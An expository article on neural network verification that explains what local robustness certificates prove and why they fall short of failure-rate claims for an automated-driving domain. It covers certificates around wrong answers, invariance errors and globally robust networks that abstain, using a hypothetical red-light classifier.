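# From Local Neural Network Certificates to Claims About a Whole Driving Domain

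## What a local certificate proves and what a driving-domain claim needs

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, which proves properties of programs mathematically instead of running them on examples. Its best-known proofs show that a network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Road vehicles use neural networks to interpret camera images, for instance to find lane markings, recognise signs or tell whether a traffic light is red. Anyone who approves such a vehicle wants to know how often the network will be wrong on the roads and in the weather for which the manufacturer specifies it. A proof covers a single image and small changes to it, while a vehicle in service records millions of images that nobody has examined. Whether many such proofs can support a claim about the whole range of driving conditions depends on exactly what the proofs establish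 and what the claim requires.

### Networks, norm balls and certificates

A trained network that classifies images is a fixed function, f. Its input x is a list of numbers, one brightness value for each colour of each pixel, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network computes a score for every class, and f(x) is the class with the highest score.

This function can be very sensitive. Changing every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see can change the class that many networks assign to it. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example.

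Making "a little" precise requires a distance. For images, this is usually the largest change in any single value, so two pictures are within 0.01 of each other if no value differs by more than 0.01. All inputs within a distance r of x form the norm ball with centre x and radius r. Image files commonly store brightness in 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the common radius of 2/255 lets each value move up or down by two levels. A person would not notice the difference. Yet each of the 3,072 values in a small picture can take up to five levels, so the ball around it holds up to 5 to the power 3,072 different stored images. That number has more than two thousand digits, so no test programme could check them all.

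A local robustness certificate is a proof of the following statement about one image x and one radius r:

for all x' within radius r of x, f(x') = f(x).

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines local robustness this way. Any x' in the ball with f(x') ≠ f(x) is a counterexample, and if there are none, the ball is a verified region.

The formula's right-hand side is the network's own answer, not the true one, so a certificate can hold around an input that the network gets wrong. The formula also contains no probability. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that tools based on automated reasoning normally treat every point in the input space as possible, even points that would never occur. This matters for driving because a ball large enough to contain a night-time version of a daytime image also contains images that no camera can form, as Ghalan, Rodgers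 and Asher note in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026).

Research communities use the word "certificate" differently. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for provable robustness, it means only a radius within which the answer provably stays the same. It is easy to convert between this radius and a verifier's verdict on a given radius. If the verifier always reaches a verdict, repeatedly halving the range of possible radii finds the largest provable one as closely as needed. Ghalan and colleagues warn that they do not use "certified" in the regulatory sense, since a bound on a network's output is not approval of a vehicle for road use.

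### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image, a radius and a time limit. It can prove that the network's answer is stable in the ball of that radius around the image, refute this with a counterexample, or stop without a verdict. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, where 0 means the answer may or may not be stable.

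A toy case shows how the proof works and why it sometimes fails. Suppose a network has a single input x, and the ball has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. The margin, meaning the score of the network's answer minus the score of the rival class, is 0.15 − a − b, where a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x). The answer stands as long as the margin is positive. The verifier works out the range of a and b when x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each lies between 0 and 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the answer stands. It is also lower than the true minimum, because a and b are never both 0.1 for the same x.

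So the verifier cuts the range at 0.5. On the left half a is 0, on the right half b is 0, and on both the margin is at least 0.05. Both bounds are positive, which proves the answer for the whole ball. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds than this, but many also alternate between bounding and cutting, which is called branch and bound. Each cut adds cases, and a large network may need more cases than the time limit allows. This also makes the compute needed to verify many regions a separate problem. Refuting the answer takes only one counterexample, which a separate search looks for, typically by taking repeated small steps that lower the margin.

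Current tools settle most competition problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 3,373 problems in the main track, covering aircraft collision avoidance, power systems and malware detection as well as images. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, leaving 209 unsettled. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark has only 45 problems, made from three networks, three randomly chosen images for each network and five radii.

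The same report's figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are more relevant here. One network, trained specifically to make proofs easier, classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved the correct answer stable at 2/255 for 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%. That leaves roughly 11% that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample within two brightness levels. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.37%, but only 60.28% of the images were certified and the timeouts more than doubled. Radius matters even more. A network of the first design, trained for 8/255, classified 57.19% of the images correctly, and only 35.49% were certified.

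A certificate also assumes that the verifier is correct. Verifiers contain bugs, which is why the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards only 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues list one wrong result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) separates the theoretical network from the deployed one. An image very close to the boundary between two classes may be classified differently by different versions of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues mention a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them.

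### What a claim about a driving domain contains

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving function is specified to work. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe one using static and dynamic attributes of the surroundings. An ODD might cover motorways with marked lanes, by day or night, without snow, at up to 100 km/h. Small differences in such a description can matter. In simulations by Ghalan and colleagues, a steering network for a highway, trained only on clear conditions, stayed in its lane in fog, but one trained the same way for an urban arterial road left its lane in fog on every run. The roads differ in type and geometry, and the researchers treat them as two separate domains.

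An ODD lists what may happen but not how often. The input distribution gives the probabilities with which inputs occur in operation, and reliability engineers call it the operational profile. Two cars with the same ODD can have quite different input distributions, for instance if one drives mostly in a rainy city at night and the other commutes on a dry motorway.

With a distribution D in hand, one can define the failure probability per input, p. This is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer on one input drawn from D. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write it as an integral over the input space:

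p = ∫ 1[f(x) is wrong] · D(x) dx.

The bracketed term is 1 where the network is wrong, meaning its output differs from the true label, and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong. The error region's share of all possible images does not enter directly. A tiny region whose images cameras record every day therefore adds more to the integral than a vast region whose images no camera ever records.

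Nobody can evaluate this integral for a real road, because neither D nor the true label of every possible image is known. Instead, one can draw a sample, count the errors and compute an upper bound on p. The sample might contain unusually few errors by chance, so the bound comes with a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would yield a true bound if repeated on fresh samples. At a 95% confidence level, at most about one repetition in twenty would produce a bound that is too low. The percentage describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular network is safe.

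The reason to want such a figure comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera function misreading its surroundings. Under the standard, manufacturers set acceptance criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures have been taken. A criterion can be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres.

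### A red-light classifier as a running example

Suppose a manufacturer has a network that classifies a small crop of the camera image as "red light" or "no red light". Engineers collect 10,000 images, drawn independently from the conditions of the ODD, and people label them. The network classifies 9,900 correctly. A verifier then tries to certify each correctly classified image at a radius of 2/255 per pixel and succeeds for 8,000. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

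| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a certificate at 2/255 | 8,000 |
| Correct, without a certificate | 1,900 |
| Wrong | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The verifier found counterexamples for some of the 1,900 images in the middle row and ran out of time on the others. The 100 errors include both red lights read as not red and the reverse. In their traffic-light example, Zhao and colleagues class reading red as green as safety-critical and reading green as red as a performance issue. The example here counts both kinds of error alike, because braking hard for a light that is not red can also cause a collision. The invented network does very well compared with the CIFAR-10 results, though telling red lights from everything else is presumably easier than sorting photographs into ten classes.

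The engineers have proved 8,000 statements, each about one image and the images within two brightness levels of it in every pixel. Even if they had proved this for all 10,000 images, they would have shown only that the answer is stable around those images. An assessor asks for a claim that the function fails at most a fraction p of the time in its domain, with a confidence level attached. The next image from the camera will hardly ever fall inside a verified region, because even moving the edge of the lamp housing by a single pixel changes the values along that edge by far more than two levels.

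The engineers can already make a claim of the second form without any proof. A hundred errors in 10,000 independent images give an estimate of 1%, and a standard calculation puts p below about 1.2% at 95% confidence, provided the images follow the input distribution. An error rate of one red light in a hundred is far too high. Certificates are attractive because engineers hope that 8,000 proofs, each covering an astronomical number of images, might justify a much smaller figure than counting errors can.

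In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to bridge this gap between local robustness evidence and system-level safety claims. They argue that a yes-or-no verdict on a region is the wrong kind of evidence to start from, since every practical application tolerates some risk. Whatever form the local evidence takes, a claim about the whole domain has several further requirements. The network's stable answer must also be correct. Someone must establish how much of the domain the verified regions cover, both as a share of the input space and as the probability that an input falls in them. Regions that the verifier could not prove need their own estimated failure rate. The argument from tested images to untested ones must be sound, and the input distribution it uses must resemble the one on the road.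 Finally, the failure probability per image must be converted into a rate of hazardous behaviour per hour or per kilometre, taking into account that repeated images of the same traffic light are not independent trials.

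## Why a stable answer can still be wrong

Each of the 8,000 certificates in the red-light example compares the network's answer on one image with its answers on nearby images. Checking whether those answers are right requires a reference outside the network. Researchers call it an oracle and write it o(x), the label a careful person would give the image x. With an oracle, one can state three properties of the norm ball around x that are easy to confuse.

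| Property | Condition on every x' in the ball around x |
|---|---|
| Robust | f(x') = f(x) |
| Astute | f(x') = o(x) |
| Correct throughout | f(x') = o(x') |

A verifier proves robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a network "astute" if it gives the centre's true label everywhere in the ball. A robust network is astute if its answer at the centre is right, which somebody has to check. For the network to be correct throughout the ball, the true label must also stay the same across it. No verifier can prove that for photographs, because nobody can write o, the function that gives the true label, as a formula.

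A network can be perfectly robust and still useless. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. Similarly, a red-light network that always answers "no red light" would be certified as robust around every image, at any radius, but would miss every red light.

The wording in the literature can obscure the difference between a stable answer and a correct one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes certified robustness as a proof that a model "yields reliable outputs" under a given threat. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) says such proofs are important because of the need for assurance that the model will not fail. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead defines a change to an image as adversarial only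 if the true label stays the same. If the network gets the unaltered image wrong, a change of zero already counts as adversarial. This definition rules out certificates around wrong answers, but applying it requires the true label, which nobody supplies during a drive.

### Certificates around wrong answers

The engineers ran the verifier only on the 9,900 images they knew the network had classified correctly. Suppose they run it on one of the 100 errors, in which low sun washes out the lamp and the network outputs "no red light" by a wide margin. The verifier returns a valid proof that the network will still miss this red light under any sensor noise within two brightness levels.

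Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, measured how often this happens. They trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and ran a verifier on 4,800 test images, including those the networks misclassified. Requiring stability at a small radius removed about 11% of the correctly classified images and about 75% of the misclassified ones, so roughly a quarter of the errors were still certified as stable.

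If a quarter of the 100 red-light errors were also certified, 25 of the 8,025 certified images would be wrong. That is an error rate of 0.3%, compared with 1% for all images and 3.8% for images without a certificate. A certificate is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but the error rate among certified images is still well above zero.

This evidence weakens as images differ more from the training data. Franco and colleagues compared how large a radius the verifier could certify for correct and for wrong answers. Their score is, in effect, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. Their best network scored 87.7% on ordinary test images and 77.2% when they rotated the images by up to 30 degrees. When they rescaled the images by random factors between 0.1 and 1, its accuracy fell to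 38.6% and the score to 54.4%. The certified radius was therefore best at separating correct from wrong answers where the network made few errors.

### Regions that cross the true class boundary

A certificate can also cover images the network gets wrong, even when it classifies the centre image correctly. For example, a distant signal in haze might have a red lamp that covers a few pixels and is only four levels brighter than the housing around it. A person who enlarges the crop says "red light", and so does the network. The ball of radius 2/255 contains an image in which the lamp is two levels darker and the housing two levels brighter, which makes the lamp vanish. If the network is certified on this ball, it also answers "red light" for the blank housing.

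The reverse case is more dangerous because the network can miss a red light. If the centre image shows a dark lamp, the ball also contains an image in which that lamp glows faintly, and a certificate for "no red light" proves that the network misses it. A radius of r levels can make a contrast of up to 2r levels appear or vanish, or 4 levels at 2/255 and 16 levels at 8/255. These changes are too small to matter for a bright lamp nearby.

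Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described such failures as errors of invariance, in which the true label changes but the network's answer does not. Ordinary adversarial examples instead exploit a network's excessive sensitivity to changes that leave the true label the same. To find errors of invariance, the researchers built a network that also runs backwards. Its final layer holds the class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). A search-based version also worked on a standard network that does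 not run backwards. Because the changes replaced the whole content of a picture, these results do not show that the errors occur inside a small norm ball.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported attacks that stay inside the ball, and found that classifiers trained for robustness were more vulnerable to them than ordinary ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then measured the effect with human judges. For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program found the closest digit from another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the image as far towards it as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and a change counted as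 successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Radius (brightness from 0 to 1) | Program-made images whose label people changed | Hand-made images whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They also tested a network with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, which fits the proof. It agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it concerns the image's label before the change.

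Training for robustness made networks more likely to miss a real change of label. On the program-made images at radius 0.3 whose label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how people prepare datasets. The MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so ambiguous shapes rarely occur among them, and a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well. A better measure of distance would help, but they prove that constructing one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

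For colour photographs, the correct label can change at a radius much smaller than 0.3, which is about 77 brightness levels, though the red-light engineers use only two. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a small study in which people viewed CIFAR-10 images that an attack program had altered by up to 8/255 to fool the paper's best network. The original label no longer suited about 10% of the altered images. The program was trying to fool the network, not to change the true label, so a search aimed at the label might find more. Verification competitions also use the 8/255 radius, and for some images a certificate at that radius can guarantee a label that does not fit every altered version.

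Later work has not found an easy substitute for human judges. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training against both kinds of error at once works better than training against them one after the other. It also reports that the earlier program for generating invariance errors mislabeled some examples, so the study uses human labels.

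Regions that cross a class boundary also produce false alarms. If the true label changes inside the ball, a correct network must change its answer too, and the verifier reports that change as a counterexample. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, estimated how often the verifier α,β-CROWN produces such false alarms. They used a group of other classifiers in place of a domain expert, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose. On one MNIST network at radius 0.03, the network's new answer met this threshold in 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%). On one CIFAR-10 network, it did so in 12 of 615 (1.95%).

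The researchers then checked these counterexamples by eye and found that the group had made mistakes in both directions. By their corrected counts, the network's answer was defensible in 79 of 695 counterexamples for MNIST (11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%) and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (5.7%). The group had recognised fewer than half of these defensible answers. So the network may be right to change its answer on some of the 1,900 red-light images without a certificate, and an automatic judge would overlook many of them.

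### Certificates on unfamiliar images

Suppose that wet snow covers the lens and the crop is an almost even grey, unlike anything in the training set. The network has only two possible answers, and it may well choose "no red light" by a wide margin. If it does, the verifier certifies that answer, even though the light behind the snow may be red. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle an additional output for images that nobody can label. That would be the right answer here, but the red-light network has no such output.

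Franco and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, certificates must hold sufficiently far from the training data for networks built from the function max(0, x), as many image classifiers are. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces, and within each piece every class score is a linear function of the pixel values. If all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by a growing factor α, the image eventually enters one piece and stays there. The gap between the winning score and any rival then grows in proportion to α, while changing each pixel value by at most ε within that piece shifts the gap by at most a fixed amount. So if every image within ε of the scaled image also lies in that piece, the certificate holds once α is large enough.

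The researchers acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to cameras, because pixel values stop at 1 and α cannot keep growing. Their experiments are more relevant to driving. They trained networks on all 43 classes of German traffic signs and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. One network was also trained on unrelated images to make it less confident about unfamiliar inputs. For that network, at the radius where 95% of the traffic signs kept their certificates, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs kept theirs. For three networks with other kinds of training, certificates separated signs from photographs only slightly better than chance.

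The results were better with MNIST as the familiar data, where unfamiliar images usually lost their certificates sooner than familiar ones. Standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs worked almost perfectly on the traffic-sign network whose training included unrelated images, but they also did poorly on the other three. Franco and colleagues recommend using such a detector alongside the verifier. Running the verifier while driving would be difficult, since on their largest network it needed about 20 minutes per radius for 1,000 images, or more than a second per image.

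### When a small region has a single true label

Researchers usually get from astuteness to correctness throughout a ball by making an assumption about the data. Yang and colleagues call a set of classes r-separated if any two images with different true labels are at least 2r apart. Two images in a ball of radius ε < r are at most 2ε apart, so under this assumption they cannot have different true labels. One correct label anywhere in the ball then determines the label for all of it, and that label and a certificate are enough to check that the network is correct throughout.

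The assumption also supports certification in principle. Yang and colleagues prove that for r-separated classes, some classifier is always both accurate and stable at radius r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. On this view, today's robust networks have poor accuracy because of how they are trained, not because accuracy and stability necessarily conflict.

They estimated the separation by measuring the distance from every training image to the nearest one with a different label and taking the smallest distance. It was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues use half of these distances, 0.369 and 0.106, as their values of r, and then work with regions of radius 0.300 and 0.100. A change of two brightness levels is far smaller than either radius.

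Apart from labelling mistakes, a finite dataset can only overstate the separation of the classes it samples, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. The same measurements are consistent with this, since the smallest distances between test and training images, which form fewer pairs, were larger, at 0.812 and 0.220. On the synthetic datasets of Dong and colleagues, the estimate of r was 0.0044 for a sparse set of points and 0.0020 for a different, denser one. Even a small drop could invalidate their CIFAR-10 radius, because a single pair of differently labelled images less than 0.2 apart would break the assumption.

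Labelling mistakes, by contrast, lower the estimated separation. One image in a set of house-number photographs appears twice with different labels, which makes the separation zero. After removing three of the 73,257 images, Yang and colleagues obtained a separation of 0.094. They say their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution the images come from.

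The MNIST value of 0.369 is compatible with the experiment with human judges because the two results concern different images. People changed the label of 21% of the program-made images at the smaller radius of 0.3, but those were altered digits that do not occur in the dataset, and the measured separation applies only to digits that do. A failure probability depends only on the inputs that occur in operation, so the measured separation could suffice, although it is the weaker statement, provided that the dataset shows which inputs occur.

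Driving data makes this doubtful. As a car approaches a signal, the first video frame that a labeller would mark "red light" looks almost the same as the frame before it. If the engineers labelled every frame, their estimate of r could fall close to the level of sensor noise. If they discarded the ambiguous frames, they would get a larger r that does not apply when the lamp is just becoming visible. Dong and colleagues conservatively assume that the network always fails in a region containing differently labelled images. Regions without any labelled image need another source for their label. Some researchers avoid the problem by tying each region to a known physical state, such as the car's position in its lane, that determines the right answer.

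### Missed objects and misplaced boxes

A traffic-light classifier needs something to crop the image around the light, usually an object detector. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score, so it can miss an object or put a box in the wrong place.

If stability only requires every box in the centre image to reappear throughout the ball, a pedestrian missed in the centre image has no effect on the certificate, because there is no box to check. If stability also forbids new boxes, the certificate proves that the detector misses the pedestrian throughout the ball.

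An object detector can be correct at the centre of the ball and provably stable, yet still misplace a box elsewhere in the ball. Engineers often compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, and accept a match at 0.5 or more. Suppose the true box is 12 pixels wide and the detected box is the same size but shifted sideways by 4 pixels. They share 8 columns of the 16 they cover, which gives exactly 0.5, so the detection counts as correct. If the verifier proves only that the detected box always matches its original position by the same rule, the box may still shift another 4 pixels. It is then 8 pixels from the truth, and the two boxes share 4 columns of 20, which gives 0.2. This cannot happen with a classifier when the ball has a single true label.

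Separation between classes does not carry over easily to object detection either. An object's true position varies continuously, so two images with slightly different true boxes can be extremely similar. In their case studies with two robots that use a detector, Dong and colleagues simplify the task before estimating r. They remove all images with more than one labelled object and treat the object's class as the label. Street scenes usually contain many objects, and overlooking one is among the most serious errors.

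### What certificates lead people to expect

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that certified robustness does not yet make models secure. Researchers often present a certificate's radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. According to Cullen and colleagues, this holds only when the true class is known, as it is in academic tests. Otherwise, the radius is the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. An attacker who has already pushed an image into the wrong class can therefore obtain a certificate for it, and the nearest different answer may be the right one. Knowing the radius can even help attackers by ruling out places to search. The paper warns that talk of guarantees may produce "security theater" and lead users to neglect other protection.

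Defenders of certification can argue that incomplete protection is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the argument that the methods are still meant for specialists, who can be expected to know the limits. They answer that people without that background will rely on the results as the methods spread.

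The traffic-sign measurements by Franco and colleagues support the defenders better than either reply does, since most errors on familiar images lost their certificates. The measurements show a statistical tendency in ordinary images, which an attacker could deliberately defeat, so they are consistent with the claim that a certificate alone cannot show whether an answer is right. For errors caused by glare or haze, the tendency is the more relevant finding, as long as the conditions resemble the training data.

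Other methods give a guarantee about the true label. In work such as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), the system returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, even after a bounded change to the image. That probability is an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration data. For an unclear signal, the set may contain both "red light" and "no red light".

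The red-light engineers could use their certificates as a filter and report the error rate among the images that pass. But to get the 0.3% in the example, they would have to label certified images and count the errors, because the certificates only determine which images are included.

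## Robustness stated for all inputs at once

The next image from a vehicle's camera almost always lies outside every ball that anyone has verified. One way around this is to prove a single statement about every image the network could receive, a property called global robustness. The obvious version requires local robustness everywhere:

for all x and x' within distance ε of each other, f(x) = f(x').

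### Why only a constant classifier is stable everywhere

No useful network satisfies this formula. We can move from any image a to any other image b in a straight line by changing all the pixel values gradually, and every point on the line is also an image. We can then choose points along the line, from a to b, so that neighbours are at most ε apart. The formula requires f to give neighbouring points the same answer, so f(a) = f(b). Since a and b could be any images, f gives the same answer for every image.

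The argument works for any connected input space, because a chain of steps, each at most ε long, links any two of its points. It also works when brightness is rounded to 256 levels. If each step may change every pixel by two levels, 128 steps lead from any stored image to any other. A red-light network that satisfied the formula at 2/255 would therefore give the same answer for a glowing red lamp and an empty sky.

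Izza and Marques-Silva point out that a common definition of certified robustness, as a guarantee around any input, amounts to the same formula. They conclude that trying to certify robustness is futile. That conclusion is too strong if a definition can allow exceptions, but the exceptions have to be chosen well.

If the formula covered only realistic images, a useful network could satisfy it, provided that realistic images with different labels were always more than ε apart. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, note that this restriction requires a formal description of the meaningful inputs, which generally does not exist.

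Another option is to bound how much the network's output changes, instead of requiring its class to stay the same. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ of each other. This suits adaptive cruise control, whose commands should not change abruptly. It is less useful for a classifier, where a tiny change in the scores can change the winning class.

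### Abstaining near the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the network an additional answer, ⊥, which means that it abstains. Its definition of robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same answer, unless at least one receives ⊥. The network can then predict different classes in different regions, as long as a band of abstentions separates them.

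Their construction uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let f_i(x) be the score of class i. A number K_i is a Lipschitz bound for this score if

|f_i(x) − f_i(x')| ≤ K_i · ‖x − x'‖ for all x and x'.

Suppose class j has the highest score at x. Within distance ε, its score can fall by at most K_j·ε, and the score of a rival i can rise by at most K_i·ε. The network therefore computes a score for abstaining:

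f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [ f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε ].

The network answers j only if f_j(x) is larger than the abstention score. For example, suppose "red light" scores 3.0, "no red light" scores 1.8, and both Lipschitz bounds are 4. At ε = 0.1 the abstention score is 1.8 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6, so the network answers "red light". At ε = 0.2 it is 3.4, so the network abstains.

Leino and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the new network does not abstain at x, it gives the original network's answer, and that answer stays the same within ε of x. This follows from the formula, since no other class's score can reach the top class's score within that distance.

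By the second theorem, a network built this way with radius ε/2 is globally robust at ε. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive a class, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. By the first theorem, the original network gives the midpoint the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class. Abstaining within ε/2 of the boundary on both sides is therefore enough to keep the classes ε apart.

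The construction needs a value for K_i that holds over the whole input space. Leino and colleagues obtain one by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. For ordinary networks, this product is far too large to be useful. They therefore train the network with ⊥ as a class that is never correct, which penalises it whenever its margin is too small for the bound. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, K_i is fixed after training, so certifying an input takes only one pass through the network.

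The network abstains on many inputs as a result. Leino and colleagues certified the correct answer for 63% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives more recent figures for a Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 81.6% of images correctly when no certificate was required. If it abstained wherever it had no certificate, the published figures would imply the following limits on its abstention rate.

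| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Implied abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 70.6% | 11.0% to 29.4% |
| 72/255 | 57.2% | 24.4% to 42.8% |
| 108/255 | 42.5% | 39.1% to 57.5% |

The range arises because the paper's figures do not show how many wrong answers also have certificates. The radii are also smaller than they look, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by two levels moves it about 111/255 by this measure, more than the largest radius in the table.

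Better training can reduce abstentions but not eliminate them. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different answers, both stable at radius ε, must be more than 2ε apart. If haze clears so slowly that successive frames differ by less than ε, a globally robust network has to abstain on at least one frame between answering "no red light" and answering "red light".

### Restricting the claim to confident answers

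The other approach leaves the network as it is and makes the claim only for confident answers. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define confidence with the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. For a radius ε and a threshold κ, they require:

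for all x and x' within ε of each other, if conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x').

The network may change its answer near a class boundary if its confidence there is at most κ. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead use the predicted class's margin over the highest-scoring other class, and look for the smallest margin above which no allowed change to the input can alter the class.

This definition compares two runs of a network, whereas an ordinary verifier examines one. Athavale and colleagues therefore use two copies of the network with identical weights and separate inputs x and x'. A solver then searches for a pair of inputs within ε of each other that receive different classes, with confidence above κ on x. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds. The solver cannot handle softmax exactly, so they approximate it, with an error that grows with the number of classes. The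 error is nearly zero for two classes, as in the red-light network, but can reach about a half for ten.

Using two copies also doubles the number of neurons. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen assign a yes-or-no variable to every neuron that computes max(0, z), and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. They reduce the number of variables by finding neurons that must behave identically in both copies. For instance, if the change blackens one corner of the image, a neuron that receives no input from that corner has the same value in both copies.

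*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) speeds up verification by directly tracking the difference between the copies. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, z), and z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 in each copy but differs by at most 0.1 between them. Bounding each output separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for both, which allows a difference of 1. Tracking the difference shows that the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

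They also weaken the definition so that it applies only when both inputs have confidence above the threshold. In their example, a network labels a picture of a dog "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a small change. At a threshold of 80%, the 2024 definition counts this as a violation, but the new one does not, because a system with this threshold would reject the "cat" answer. If rejecting an answer counts as ⊥, the new definition matches that of Leino and colleagues. The two approaches therefore lead to the same kind of claim but differ in how the network decides when to abstain and how engineers prove the result.

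A proof can succeed at a threshold too high to be useful. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested a 550-neuron network on MNIST, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. On average over pairs of classes, the margin needed for stability was between 49% and 59% of the largest margin the network can produce for any input. The largest margin on any image in the dataset was 30%, so at this threshold the network would typically reject every real digit. Shifting the image by one to three pixels along each axis raised the required margin to 93%. The proof has to cover noise images as well as digits, and some noise images receive very high scores. Results were better for a 2,077-neuron network with changes of up to 0.05, where the required margin was 25% and the dataset maximum was 42%.

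### How large a network each method can handle

| Work | What it proves | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | Confident answers are stable | 50 neurons, records about people |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024 | Answers with a large margin are stable | 2,077 neurons, MNIST |
| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | Confident answers are stable, or do not conflict | 500 neurons, 561 sensor readings |
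| Fukuda and colleagues, 2026 | Outputs change little inside a chosen box | 9,518 neurons, MNIST |
| *LipNeXt* (2026) | Answers with a sufficient Lipschitz margin are stable | About a billion parameters, ImageNet |

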